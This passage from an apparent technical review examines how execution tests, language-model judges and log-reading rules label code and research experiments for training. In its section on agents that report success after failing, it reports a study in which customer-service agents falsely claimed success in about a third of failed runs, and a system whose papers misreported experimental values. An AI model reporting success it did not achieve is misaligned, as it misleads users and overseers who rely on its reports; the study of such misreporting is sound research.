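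Using a judge to evaluate the trained model can also hide a failure. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) revisited an earlier study that had trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using rewards from either execution tests or a strong judge. Fetanat generated new answers from the released models on the same 421 coding problems and compared them with answers saved from the first run. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct judged both sets with access to the correct solution for each problem.

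The table gives percentages. "32 attempts" means the chance that at least one of 32 answers succeeds.

| | Original model | Trained on test rewards | Trained on judge rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid Python, first run | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Invalid Python, second run | 0.40 | 63.04 | 66.90 |
| Judge's score, 32 attempts, first run | 95.96 | 95.72 | 96.67 |
| Judge's score, 32 attempts, second run | 96.10 | 92.70 | 93.95 |
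| Test score, 32 attempts, second run | 42.88 | 26.32 | 24.73 |
| Test score, one attempt, second run | 33.74 | 12.39 | 11.42 |

Almost two thirds of the trained models' new answers couldn't run, usually because of an extra closing bracket, but the judge's scores fell by only about three points. The judge approved about 60% of the invalid answers, and one approved answer in 32 attempts counts as a success. Fetanat also added a stray bracket to nearly all of the original model's answers. None of the programs could run, but the judge's score at 32 attempts was still 91.9%.

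The cause of the damage is unknown. The model files may have been faulty, or the software may have loaded them or formatted the prompts differently the second time. The records that would identify the cause, such as checksums of the files, don't exist. Both trained models broke in the same way, so the damage is not evidence that either reward was better.

Fetanat reports judge scores but no test scores for the first run, in which the programs were valid. The model trained on judge rewards scored about one point higher than the one trained on test rewards, a difference of four problems out of 421, and neither scored clearly higher than the untrained model. In the second run, about a third of each model's valid answers passed the tests. This weakly suggests that the two kinds of training had similar effects, but the answers that remained valid tended to be shorter, so they may have been for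 easier problems.

Using a larger judge did not help. The 72-billion-parameter judge approved about twice as many of the invalid answers as Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which is a tenth of its size and approved about 30%. The simple remedy is a syntax check, which takes almost no time and needs no tests. With the check added, the judge's one-attempt score for the model trained on judge rewards fell from 68.10% to 27.59%.

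The test scores were also seriously flawed. The prompts for the 257 MBPP problems left out the name of the function that the tests call, so a correct program failed if its function had a different name. When Fetanat supplied the names and generated new answers, the original model's success rate on MBPP with 128 attempts rose from 12.45% to 79.38%.

With 128 attempts, the original model scored 97% across both benchmarks when graded by the judge and 44% when graded by the tests. Using the corrected MBPP figure would raise the test score to about 85%. Most of the 53-point gap therefore came from false negatives in the execution labels, and the judge's leniency and any other causes account for only about 12 points. A policy trained on those tests would have learned to guess function names as well as to solve problems.

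### Finding the step that went wrong

Judges do worse when they have to explain why a long task failed. A coding agent may take 60 steps trying to fix a bug, and a developer who wants to reward or punish individual steps needs to know where a failed attempt went wrong. Usually, a person or a language model reads the record and marks the first mistake.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, compared such labels with measurements. They took failed attempts at real software problems, rebuilt the state of the computer after a given step, and let the agent continue from there many times. The share of continuations that succeeded is the *prefix value* V. The cost of step t is

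drop = V(after step t − 1) − V(after step t)

In one attempt, the agent ran an ordinary search at step 6 and focused on the wrong part of the code. Of 32 continuations from before that step, nine succeeded, while none of the 32 from after it did. A reader looking for mistakes could easily overlook the search and blame the later faulty edit.

Four judges (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and OpenAI o3) read 47 failed attempts by an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B. In their 188 answers, the judges marked a step as a mistake 162 times and found no mistake 26 times. Of the marked steps, 107 (66%) showed no drop, and only seven were the step with the largest drop. The two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also found a mistake in eight of ten successful attempts. The results were similar with a weaker agent.

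These figures understate the judges' performance for two reasons. First, the team usually measured V with only 16 continuations on each side of a marked step, so noise could easily hide a real drop of 0.1. Second, many failures had no single cause. In 30 of the 47 attempts, the chance of success declined over several steps. In a simulation, Shen and colleagues' own full procedure found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time, using about 276 continuations per attempt.

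A marked step can also be a real mistake without lowering V, if the agent would usually have recovered from it or was already likely to fail. But for training, the drop in V matters, because punishing a step that didn't lower V won't make the policy more successful.

Shen and colleagues also tested how useful the labels are by estimating the effect of restarting the agent at points chosen using them. Restarting at points chosen from the measurements raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at points labelled by a judge lowered it by between 0.03 and 0.08, partly because this would also have interrupted attempts that were going well. The comparison is biased towards the measurements, since it assumes that restarts based on them would never interrupt a successful attempt. However, in 240 real restarts at the measured points, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared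 with an estimated 26% if it had carried on.

A software engineer also marked mistakes in a subset of the same attempts, and five of the ten marks the team could check showed no drop. So finding causes by reading a record seems hard for people as well as AI judges. The study didn't train anything on either kind of label.

### When running the tests gives the worse reward

Execution results are not always the better reward. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two diffusion language models, which write a program by filling in masked words over many passes instead of from left to right. They kept the training method fixed and changed only the reward. One version used test results, and another used the score from Pylint, a standard tool that checks for faults such as undefined names and unreachable code without running the program. Pylint applies fixed rules, so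 this experiment does not compare execution with a language-model judge.

These are the results for DiffuCoder, one of the models, after training on hard problems. A problem counts as solved only if three separate answers all pass.

| Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| Pylint score | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |
| Whether the answer contains any code | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |
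| Test results, with hints during training | 68.1 | 60.9 | 16.3 |

Pylint's lead over test results is large on HumanEval and small elsewhere. The other model, Dream-Coder, scored 1.8 points higher on HumanEval when trained with Pylint than with test results, and about the same on the other two benchmarks. Using Pylint also made training about 9% faster per attempt.

To explain why Pylint scores worked better than test results as a reward, Ouyang and colleagues point to how rarely the policy passed the tests, which was almost never. If each attempt has a 1% chance of passing, about 90% of groups of ten attempts contain no pass, and those groups give GRPO no training signal. Pylint gives different scores to different failed programs, so there is always a signal. The result doesn't show that Pylint recognises good programs better than tests do, because a reward for producing any code at all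 did almost as well on HumanEval, and that reward carries no information about whether the code works.

The last row of the table supports this explanation. The hints revealed a random quarter of the correct solution during training, which made success more common, and the tests then worked slightly better than Pylint had without hints. The evidence is not entirely consistent, because some other amounts and kinds of hint helped much less. For example, revealing a random half of the solution left the HumanEval score at 54.5.

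*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) gives a cleaner demonstration because the source of the reward stays the same. The task was to write programs that would be accepted by a formal verifier, a tool that checks mathematical proofs about code. A policy trained with a reward of 1 for full acceptance and 0 otherwise solved 71.0% of code-generation problems. Adding partial credit for each part of the proof that succeeded raised this to 93.5%. On a second task, repairing the annotations that the proof relies on, partial credit made little difference (76.7% versus 75.2%).

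Grading alone can therefore change a result by more than 20 points. This matters when comparing execution and judge labels because execution labels are often a pass or a fail, while a judge can easily give a score out of ten. If the judge's labels train the better policy, it may be because they are graded rather than because they are more accurate. The advantage that CodeScaler, the reward model for code, had over test results may have the same explanation. A fair swap would give both labels the same form, either by turning the judge's scores into passes and fails or by counting how many tests each program passes, as Plesner and colleagues did.

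### The missing experiment on research ideas

All of these swaps concern code. None of the studies of research ideas described so far trains the same reward model on the same ideas twice, once with execution labels and once with judge labels. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) comes fairly close for code, comparing a fixed learned scorer with one that keeps retraining on the executed results of the programs it selects. But only the second scorer gets new labels, so the comparison changes two things at once.

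The results from code don't show which way a judge would err on research ideas. GPT-5.4 mini rejected too many working functions, whereas the human reviewers in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* often assumed that a proposed method would work. The 30-billion-parameter judge nearly matched real tests on code, but a judge of research proposals would probably do less well. The code judges could read unit tests, while a judge of proposals would have to predict the result from the description alone.

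Much of the material for the experiment already exists. Lu and colleagues trained a policy on 1,500 research ideas with measured scores. A judge could score the same ideas cheaply, and ranking the ideas within each paper would put both sets of scores in the same form. The same small model could then be trained on each set. The main expense would be running the new ideas from both policies to see which were better. Ten ideas per policy, the number Lu and colleagues used, would be too few unless the difference were very large.

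For reward models, Wen and colleagues' 6,000 training pairs would serve the same purpose. The test should use new ideas that someone has run, including ideas that failed. Distinguishing a reward model that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 64% of the time would take roughly 500 test pairs, about 15 times the 33 unpublished pairs that Wen and colleagues had.

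## How execution logs become success, failure and uncertain labels

An execution log records what happened in a run but not whether the idea behind it worked. A developer has to choose a rule for turning the log into a label, and two reasonable rules can give the same run opposite labels.

Any such rule has to settle whether the run finished validly and whether the result supports the idea. The second question has an answer only if the run was valid:

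| Did the run finish validly? | Result | Label for the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Clearly better than the baseline | Success |
| Yes | Clearly worse than the baseline | Failure |
| Yes | Too close to call | Uncertain |
| No | None, whatever numbers the log contains | Uncertain |

An exit status of zero doesn't make a run valid, because a script can end normally after loading the wrong dataset or measuring accuracy on the examples it trained on. Labelling a time-limited run also requires checking how it spent the time. Si and colleagues' nanoGPT experiments measured how far a recipe could lower the loss in 25 minutes, so a bad result was valid if the method learned too slowly. If a run had spent the 25 minutes waiting for a download, its log would contain no evidence about the method.

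### When is a crash evidence against an idea?

A crash is evidence against an idea only if bad ideas crash more often than good ones. Suppose 30% of the ideas in a batch would work, and 40% of both good and bad ideas crash. Then 30% of the crashed ideas would have worked, the same share as in the whole batch, so a crash carries no information about whether an idea is good. If the good ideas are more complicated and crash 60% of the time, while bad ideas still crash 40% of the time, then 39% of the crashed ideas would have worked, so a crash slightly raises the chance that an idea is good.

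Si and colleagues found that the same ideas failed to run far more often with one implementer than with another. Crashes are also most common at the most important stage of an experiment, implementing the proposed method. *EvoScientist* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent proposes research ideas, another writes and runs the experiments, and a third records lessons for later projects. Only 20.3% of attempts to implement the proposed method ran and produced valid output, compared with 34% across all four experiment stages. After the system had learned from earlier projects, the average rose to 45%, but the rate for implementing the method rose only to 21.6%. Counting each crashed attempt as a failed idea would have rejected most ideas before anyone had tested them.

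The rule is different for code, where the label describes the program itself. A program that crashes on a valid input is bad, unless the crash comes from a fault in the tests or the machine, such as the missing function names that Fetanat found in a set of coding prompts.

### Five rules in use

The simplest rule is Si and colleagues' reward, which is zero for failed runs. It uses one scale for both whether a run failed and how well the method performed, so a crash scores below the worst result any working method could get.

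EvoScientist gives each idea one of three labels. The first is "failed" for lack of an executable version, used when the engineering agent can't find working code within its budget. The second is "failed" because the experiments finished and the method did worse than the baseline. Everything else is "not failed", which covers both "validated" and "inconclusive" ideas. A fixed rule assigns the first label, and a language model assigns the other two based on the experiment report.

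The system uses these labels to build a memory of failed ideas, not to train a model. It stores each failed idea with the likely cause and advice on avoiding it, and adds the most relevant entries to later prompts. These records seem to affect what it proposes. Lyu and colleagues compared the full system with a version that had no failure records, using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge on 30 research topics. The version without records lost on feasibility in 63% of comparisons and won in 10%. It also lost slightly more often than it won on novelty, so there is no sign that the records made the ideas less novel. But the judge only read the ideas, and an idea can look more feasible because it is easier to code.

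*EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that labels each experiment's execution as valid, failed or missing, and separately labels the hypothesis as supported, mixed, unsupported or not assessable. Before the run, an agent writes down what the hypothesis predicts, which result would count against it, and what would make the run valid. When reading the results, the system is instructed not to infer success from a plan or from the code alone. It is also instructed to keep negative results as findings, so it doesn't try to repair an experiment just because the result contradicted the hypothesis.

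*Stateful Discovery* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) describes a similar system that explores datasets without a set question. After each analysis, a language model marks every hypothesis as supported, weakened, refuted or inconclusive. The system uses these verdicts to choose what to investigate next and how strongly to word its claims. Both systems use their labels to manage research and keep records, but neither trains a model on them.

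In their work on coding, Nechnech and colleagues did use the last scheme to train a model. They labelled each function as a pass, a fail or null. Null meant that the function had no valid test, not that its result was unclear. A valid test had to run the function, depend on its output and pass on the known solution. About 17% of the functions that could have had a test had no valid one.

### The same four runs under each rule

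Suppose a baseline averages 48.0% accuracy over three seeds, and a developer tests each new idea with three seeds as well. The standard deviation between seeds is 1.0 point for the baseline and for each idea. A t-test divides the difference between the two averages by its standard error:

t = (new average − 48.0) / √(1.0²/3 + 1.0²/3) = (new average − 48.0) / 0.816

Six runs give four degrees of freedom, so a difference is significant at the two-sided 5% level if the absolute value of t is above 2.776. The new average therefore has to differ from the baseline by at least 2.27 points.

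One idea averages 51.0 (t = 3.67) and counts as a success. Another averages 45.0 (t = −3.67) and counts as a failure. A third averages 49.0 (t = 1.22) and is uncertain. The fourth runs out of memory before it produces a score, so it gets no label.

| Rule | 51.0 | 49.0 | 45.0 | Out of memory | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0 | Training reward |
| Lyu and colleagues | Not failed | Not failed | Failed | Failed, if no attempt works | Memory for later prompts |
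| Chen and colleagues | Supported | Inconclusive | Refuted | Inconclusive | Choosing the next analysis |
| Ren and colleagues | Valid, supported | Valid, mixed | Valid, unsupported | Failed, not assessable | Records and repairs |
| Nechnech and colleagues | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Training labels |

Some of these entries require interpretation. In the two research systems with written verdicts, a language model decides the verdict without needing a t-test. Nechnech and colleagues' labels are for code, so the last row uses "significantly better than the baseline" as the test. The label would be null only if there were no baseline to compare with.

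Lyu and colleagues' rule has no margin for noise. It would count an average of 47.9 as a failure but not 48.1, although three seeds are too few to distinguish the two. Ren and colleagues' verdicts have no option for a valid run with too little data. "Mixed" could mean that the idea helped on one dataset and hurt on another, or that there were too few seeds to know.

"Uncertain" also differs from "no effect". The 95% confidence interval for the third idea runs from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 3.3, so a gain of two points, which might be worth having, is still possible. With many more runs, the interval might shrink to between −0.2 and 0.3, and the developer could then say with some confidence that the idea makes no useful difference. A reward model could learn from that result, but not from the original, wider interval.

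### What to do with uncertain runs

The simplest way to handle uncertain results is to drop them, but this leaves a biased sample. It excludes ideas that were too hard to implement and ideas with small effects, and it exaggerates the effects of the ideas that remain. In the example, an idea with a true gain of one point enters the training set as a success only if luck raises its measured gain to at least 2.27 points, more than twice its real size. A reward model trained on the size of the gains would then overestimate the gains from similar ideas.

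Masking has the same effect on the label it removes, but the rest of the example remains useful. For instance, the out-of-memory run can still teach a model to predict crashes. In Nechnech and colleagues' experiment, a program with an untested function still contributed the labels for its other functions and its overall pass or fail label. But the function loss is averaged over all functions, including masked ones, so if only two of a program's four functions have labels, each gets a weight of one quarter instead of one half. Programs that are hard to test therefore have less influence on training.

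Masking every disagreement can also remove useful labels. Nechnech and colleagues' training set of 11,440 programs contained 1,397 conflicts in which a program passed the problem's tests but one of its functions failed its unit tests. When they masked conflicts between program and function labels, the policy's score fell from 12.8% to 11.5% on BigCodeBench Hard, the same as with no function labels, and from 12.7% to 11.9% on LiveCodeBench. The drop on BigCodeBench Hard is only two problems, so the evidence is weak. Keeping these labels still makes sense because the function's tests may cover an edge case that the program's tests miss, in which case both labels are right.

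#### Soft labels

A soft label replaces pass or fail with a probability. For the idea that averaged 49.0, the t-distribution gives a probability of about 0.86 that the true effect is positive, if gains and losses were equally likely beforehand. The developer can use z = 0.86 in the cross-entropy loss. For a preference pair with probability q that the first output is better, the loss becomes

loss = −[q log σ(Δ) + (1 − q) log σ(−Δ)]

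where Δ is the difference between the two scores. With a hard label, training can always lower the loss by pushing the scores further apart. With q = 0.86, the loss is lowest when Δ is about 1.8, so the model learns a moderate preference.

The probability is hard to choose. Most kinds of idea in Si and colleagues' search did worse than changing nothing, so gains and losses weren't equally likely. If the true effects of new ideas average −1 point, with a standard deviation of one point, the same measurement gives a probability of only about 0.62. A developer who ignores this will make the reward model score close results too high.

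Unlike masking, a soft label of 0.5 for a crash can shift the reward model's predictions. If the model gives the idea a 20% chance of success, the label pushes that estimate up. Over many crashes, the model would learn to predict that hard-to-implement ideas succeed half the time, although nobody has measured their success rate.

#### Running the experiment again

More runs are the only remedy that adds information. They use more compute, and they can introduce a bias if the developer stops as soon as the result is significant, because each check at the 5% level is another chance for an idea with no effect to look like a success or a failure. It is safer to fix the number of extra runs in advance, include every run in the final average, and use a stricter threshold for repeated checks.

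Rerunning only the disappointing results is worse, because an idea that scored 49.0 through bad luck gets another chance while one that scored 51.0 through good luck keeps its label. For crashes, changing the implementation makes more sense than changing the seed, since the same faulty code will usually crash again.

#### Counting a crash as a failure

Scoring crashes as zero is cheap and gives the policy a reason to write proposals that run. But in GRPO, it also changes the training signal for every other idea in the group. The table shows the advantages of the four example ideas under three ways of treating the crash:

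| Treatment of the crash | 51.0 | 49.0 | 45.0 | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.42 | −1.72 |
| Left out of the group | 1.07 | 0.27 | −1.34 | None |
| Scored as the baseline, 0.48 | 1.27 | 0.35 | −1.50 | −0.12 |

If the crashed run gets a reward of zero, the group's average falls to 0.36, and every idea that runs scores above it. Even the idea that lowered accuracy by three points gets a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely. The zero also shrinks the gap between the advantages of the best and worst working ideas to 0.28, compared with 2.41 when the crash is left out. These effects may partly explain why Si and colleagues' policy settled on simple changes that reliably ran.

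Masking has to happen before the algorithm computes the group's average and standard deviation. If the crashed run has no weight in the loss but its zero stays in the average, the harmful idea still gets its advantage of 0.42.

Leaving crashes out removes any penalty on the policy for proposing ideas that nobody can implement. Giving a crash the same score as the baseline is a reasonable compromise, because a developer would keep the existing method after a failed attempt. A small separate penalty for crashes would still favour workable proposals without treating crashes as worse than proposals that lower performance.

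### Should a partly correct program get partial credit?

Programs that pass only some of their tests raise a similar problem. A program that passes eight tests out of ten is wrong but may be close to right. A *binary reward* gives it 0, while a *pass-rate reward* gives it 0.8. The pass rate seems more informative, especially on hard problems where no program in the group passes every test and a binary reward therefore provides no training signal for GRPO.

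Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared the two with all other settings fixed. They trained three models on about 3,500 programming problems, with 16 attempts per problem in each group, and tested them on 403 others. They also repeated one comparison with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each reward with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. These are the percentages of test problems solved, with one attempt and with at least one success in 16:

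| Model and algorithm | Binary, 1 attempt | Pass rate, 1 attempt | Binary, 16 attempts | Pass rate, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With one attempt, the two rewards performed about equally except on Qwen3-4B, where the binary reward did better. With 16 attempts, the binary reward led in all four comparisons, but only by seven to nine problems.

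The pass-rate reward sped up early training in the first comparison, but the advantage faded. Li and colleagues therefore tried using it for the first third of training, then switching to the binary reward. This gave 40.6% with one attempt and 57.8% with 16, almost the same as using the binary reward throughout. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help either.

#### Why partial passes mislead

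The pass-rate reward was detailed enough, since 77.5% of the groups that gave any training signal contained at least three different reward values. However, it rewarded the wrong things.

In one problem, the task was to replace each entry in a grid with the product of all the other entries, modulo 12,345. A brute-force program computed the full product as one huge number and divided it by each entry. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program used a much better approach but passed fewer tests because of a logical error. Training with a pass-rate reward made the brute-force method more likely and the better approach less likely, although the second program needed only a small correction.

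To see how common this was, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which none of the policy's 16 attempts had passed every test. They applied one small training update for each group of 16 attempts and measured how much it changed the probability of a known correct solution. The average change was close to zero. Updates from individual attempts often pointed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

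They then had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed attempt with the correct solution. Attempts counted as helpful if a small fix could repair them, and as harmful if they used the wrong algorithm, were too slow or fit only the given tests. In 225 of the 392 groups (57%), at least one harmful attempt had a positive advantage while a helpful one had a negative advantage. The exact share is uncertain because DeepSeek-R1 assigned these categories, but the measured updates support the same explanation.

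Partial credit worked much better in the earlier example of programs with mathematical proofs, probably because a part of a proof that the verifier has accepted can usually stay in the finished proof. Passing a test doesn't show that the code can be kept, because a program can pass one test with a method that will never pass them all.

The result is also not evidence against graded rewards for research experiments. A test pass rate is a proxy for the real goal, a fully correct program. When the goal is higher accuracy, 51% is better than 49%, apart from noise. Rewarding an idea for the share of benchmarks on which it beats the baseline would be more like rewarding a test pass rate, because the idea could win narrowly on eight benchmarks and fail badly on the two that matter.

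### Who reads the log?

A short script can read an exit status or a final accuracy without error. Developers use language models when the log is long and untidy, or when the label depends on something the log doesn't record in a separate field. These labels come from executed runs, but they can still be wrong if the model misjudges the log.

Some of these mistakes are misreported numbers. Ren and colleagues found that 53% of the experimental values in papers written by the AI system AutoResearchClaw matched the execution records, compared with 88% for EviGraph and 96% for NanoResearch. All three used the same language model, so the differences came from how the systems handled their records. A developer who takes labels from an agent's written report rather than the metrics file could inherit many wrong values.

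#### Agents that report success after failing

The agent that did the work is a particularly poor source of labels. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 9,876 runs in which AI agents handled simulated customer-service requests, such as changing a flight. The benchmark checks the final state of a database, so it is possible to compare what the agent said with what it did. The agent failed in 1,730 runs.

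Advani sorted the failures with simple text rules. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" in the closing message counted as a claim of success, and phrases such as "unable" or "I cannot" counted as an admission of failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. The agent claimed success in 616 failures (36%) and admitted failure in 753 (44%), and its message was ambiguous in 361 (21%). Labels taken from the agents' own claims would therefore have had a false-positive rate of at least 36%.

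A person then checked 200 of the classified messages. The text rules, which are a list of phrases, agreed with the human labels on 91.5% of them. GPT-5, given the same definitions, agreed on 83.5%.

However, the comparison favours the rules because the sample left out the ambiguous messages. If those messages count as undecided, the rules gave a correct answer for about 72% of all failures. It is unknown how GPT-5 would have done on the ambiguous messages. The rules and GPT-5 also only had to recognise what the agent had claimed, not work out whether the request had succeeded.

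In a separate test, five language models read whole runs and judged whether the agent had completed the task. Their scores separated real successes from false claims of success with an AUC of at most 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the best result when Advani removed the agent's closing message, which raised the model's AUC from 0.58 to 0.64. When Advani kept the closing message and added the full task specification, the AUC was 0.63. The agent's confident closing message seems to have influenced the model's scores more than the record of the agent's actions did.

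A small classifier based on word counts, trained on labelled runs, scored 0.83 on new tasks. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false claims and the best judge caught 13%. As with the predictors of research results, this compares a trained model with untrained ones. The classifier's score fell to about 0.69 when it was trained on airline requests and tested on retail requests, or the reverse, so a developer would need some labelled runs from each new kind of task.

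These judges assessed customer-service runs without seeing the final database. Logs from machine-learning experiments are easier to judge in one respect, because they usually contain the measured result. The judges are also older than the strongest models of late 2026. Regardless of these differences, the safest design is to have a script read the status and the score, and to give the agent's summary no influence on the label.

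#### Judges that see the program run

Execution output can still make a judge more accurate. For *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) collected 4,731 votes, each from a person who had compared two AI-written programs and could run both. Most of the programs were websites, games or others with visible output. Fifteen language models then predicted each vote as a win for one side or a tie, first from the code alone and then from the code and its output, including text logs and screenshots.

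Thirteen of the fifteen judges became more accurate with the output. These are the percentages of votes that four of them predicted correctly, without and with it:

| Judge | All tasks | Web design | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7 → 66.2 | 61.6 → 65.8 | 52.2 → 63.1 |
| GPT-4o | 54.6 → 63.8 | 57.7 → 65.0 | 43.8 → 57.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7 → 62.3 | 59.1 → 62.4 | 52.0 → 57.9 |
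| InternVL3-78B | 57.3 → 46.8 | 60.0 → 42.9 | 50.7 → 54.5 |

InternVL3-78B got much worse overall but improved on problem solving, where the output is more often text. A smaller model from the same family showed the same pattern. This suggests that the screenshots caused the drop, rather than execution results in general. A developer should therefore test a judge on the kind of log it will be given.

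Even the best judge disagreed with a third of the votes. Some of this disagreement may arise because the judges saw only the first screenshot of an interactive program, while the voters could click through it. The votes reflect design preferences as well as whether the program worked, so even a judge that read every log perfectly would still disagree with some of them.

### Good results that don't support the idea

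A run can finish validly and beat the baseline by a wide margin without showing that the idea works. In one EviGraph project on classifying short texts, the system set out to address needlessly complicated final layers in classifiers, but its hypothesis was about the model's attention patterns. The experiment ran without errors, and a rule based only on status and score would have accepted it. A language model acting as a judge compared the hypothesis with the original problem and detected the mismatch, so the system rewrote the hypothesis and repeated the later steps.

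More often, the experiment tests the right idea but something else could have produced the result. Controls are extra runs or analyses that check for this. Chen and colleagues require a set of controls for every hypothesis, including tests of rival explanations, checks for flaws in the data, and checks that the result holds after small changes to the analysis.

The main example in Stateful Discovery tests the hypothesis that reading faster reduces accuracy more for dyslexic readers than for other readers. The analysis found a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction, and differences between the pages people read didn't explain it. But when the system re-estimated the effect on random resamples of the data, the results were inconclusive. A rule based on significance alone would have recorded a success, whereas Stateful Discovery called the hypothesis partly supported, kept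 the claim cautious and left the question open for later analysis.

The same problem affects the difficulty proposal that Si and colleagues ran, because it also changed the hyperparameters. The missing control is the original recipe with the new hyperparameters and the old mix of problems. If the control did equally well, the proposal as a whole would still be a success, but the label for the difficulty idea would have to change. Until someone runs it, the label for that idea alone is uncertain.

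## Random error in experiment results and its effect on training

Running the same code twice can give two different results, so an execution label is sometimes wrong by chance. Training can tolerate many such errors, because errors unrelated to the output tend to cancel out over many examples. However, the policy learns from errors that recur for the same kind of output.

Gupta and Joshi call an error random if it depends only on whether the output is good, and not on anything else about the task or the output. By that standard, most sources of chance error are only partly random:

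| Source | Random part | Part that recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Starting weights and order of the data | Unstable methods vary more, so they have more lucky wins |
| Small test set | Which questions happen to be in it | Any method that suits those questions gains in every run |
| Tests that pass and fail on the same code | Small differences in timing | Slow programs fail more often |
| Timeouts | How busy the machine is | Slow methods and long answers run out of time more often |
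| Faulty implementation | Occasional slips by the coding model | Complicated ideas fail more often |

Running more seeds doesn't reduce the error that comes from a small test set. If a method's true accuracy is 50% and the test has 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. Part of this error cancels when two methods answer the same questions, but if one of them happens to suit those 200 questions, it will score higher with every seed.

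Programmers call a test *flaky* if it can both pass and fail on the same code. *A Dataset of Reproducible Flaky-Test Failures* (Rafi, Sumon and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,115 such tests from Java projects. One test wrote out the same settings twice and checked that the two outputs were identical. Each output included the time to the nearest second, so the test passed only if both had the same timestamp. When Rafi and colleagues added a two-second delay between the outputs, the test failed every time. A slow program would cause a similar delay, so this test's errors would mainly affect slow programs.

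Other flaky tests depend on the order the tests run in, or on the order in which a program lists items that have no set order. These failures look random only while the order varies. If a developer keeps the order constant, the test gives the same result every time, but that result may be wrong.

Time and length limits can also cause recurring errors. In the coding experiments by Rad and colleagues, the training software gave no reward to answers that exceeded the length limit. They point out that this creates extra false negatives when the policy starts to write longer answers.

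### How many runs does it take to rank two ideas?

Suppose one idea truly scores 0.5 points higher than another, and the standard deviation between runs is 1.0 point for both. If a developer runs each idea n times, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of √(2/n). The probability that the better idea comes out ahead is therefore

P = Φ(0.5 / √(2/n))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed measurement falls less than x standard deviations above its mean.

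| Runs per idea | Better idea comes out ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 8 | 84% |
| 22 | 95% |

With one run for each side of a pair, more than a third of the preference pairs would have the wrong label. With eight runs for each side, 16% would still be wrong. For the nanoGPT recipe, at about 3.3 GPU-hours per run, the 16 runs for one pair would take 53 GPU-hours. If the true difference were half as large, the same accuracy would take four times as many runs.

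### How wrong labels lower measured accuracy

Errors in test labels make a good predictor look worse than it is. Suppose a predictor is right about 80% of pairs, and 10% of the labels used to test it are wrong, independently of the predictor's own mistakes. It gets credit when it and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The predictor therefore appears 74% accurate, and even a perfect one would appear only 90% accurate. If e is the share of wrong labels, a developer can recover the true accuracy with

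true accuracy = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

For example, Wen and colleagues' predictor scored 77% on test pairs with 2.5% of the labels wrong. If the label errors were independent of the predictor's errors, its true accuracy was about 78%. Before the labels were checked, 11% were wrong, and at that rate the predictor would have appeared about 72% accurate.

The correction fails if the labels and the predictor share mistakes. In the example with 10% wrong labels, the measured accuracy could range from 70%, if all the wrong labels fell on pairs that the predictor got right, to 90%, if they all fell on pairs that it got wrong. Shared mistakes are a risk with published results, because both the labels and the predictor can favour the method that a paper proposes.

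### Measuring the error that no predictor can remove

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this kind of limit for machine-learning experiments. The benchmark tests how well models design experiments, which a separate coding agent then carries out. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 of these experiments on four tasks. Each model saw the experiment's description and earlier experiments from the same project with their scores.

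Each prediction's error is its distance from the actual score, divided by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the project and capped at 2. An error of 1 means that the prediction missed by as much as the score had moved, on average, from one experiment to the next. Always predicting the last score gave an average error of 0.608, and always predicting the best score so far gave 0.561.

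Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 of the experiments nine times each with new seeds to find out how much of the error was due to chance. They calculated from the spread of the results that a predictor that always predicted an experiment's true average would still have an error of 0.211, about a third of the 0.608 error from repeating the last score. The models they tested had errors about halfway between these two values.

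The real limit is higher, because the repeats varied only the training and scoring. The coding agent can also implement the same description in several correct but slightly different ways, and Jaffe and Sherburn didn't measure how much this changes the score. They also designed the tasks to have low scoring noise, so chance probably matters more in ordinary research.

The study also shows how noise can get into an agent's records. The strongest human participants measured the spread between runs in their first experiment, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that spread. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the best models tested, rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. Labels taken from such an agent's logs will mostly come from single runs.

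### Rerunning tests to find unstable tasks

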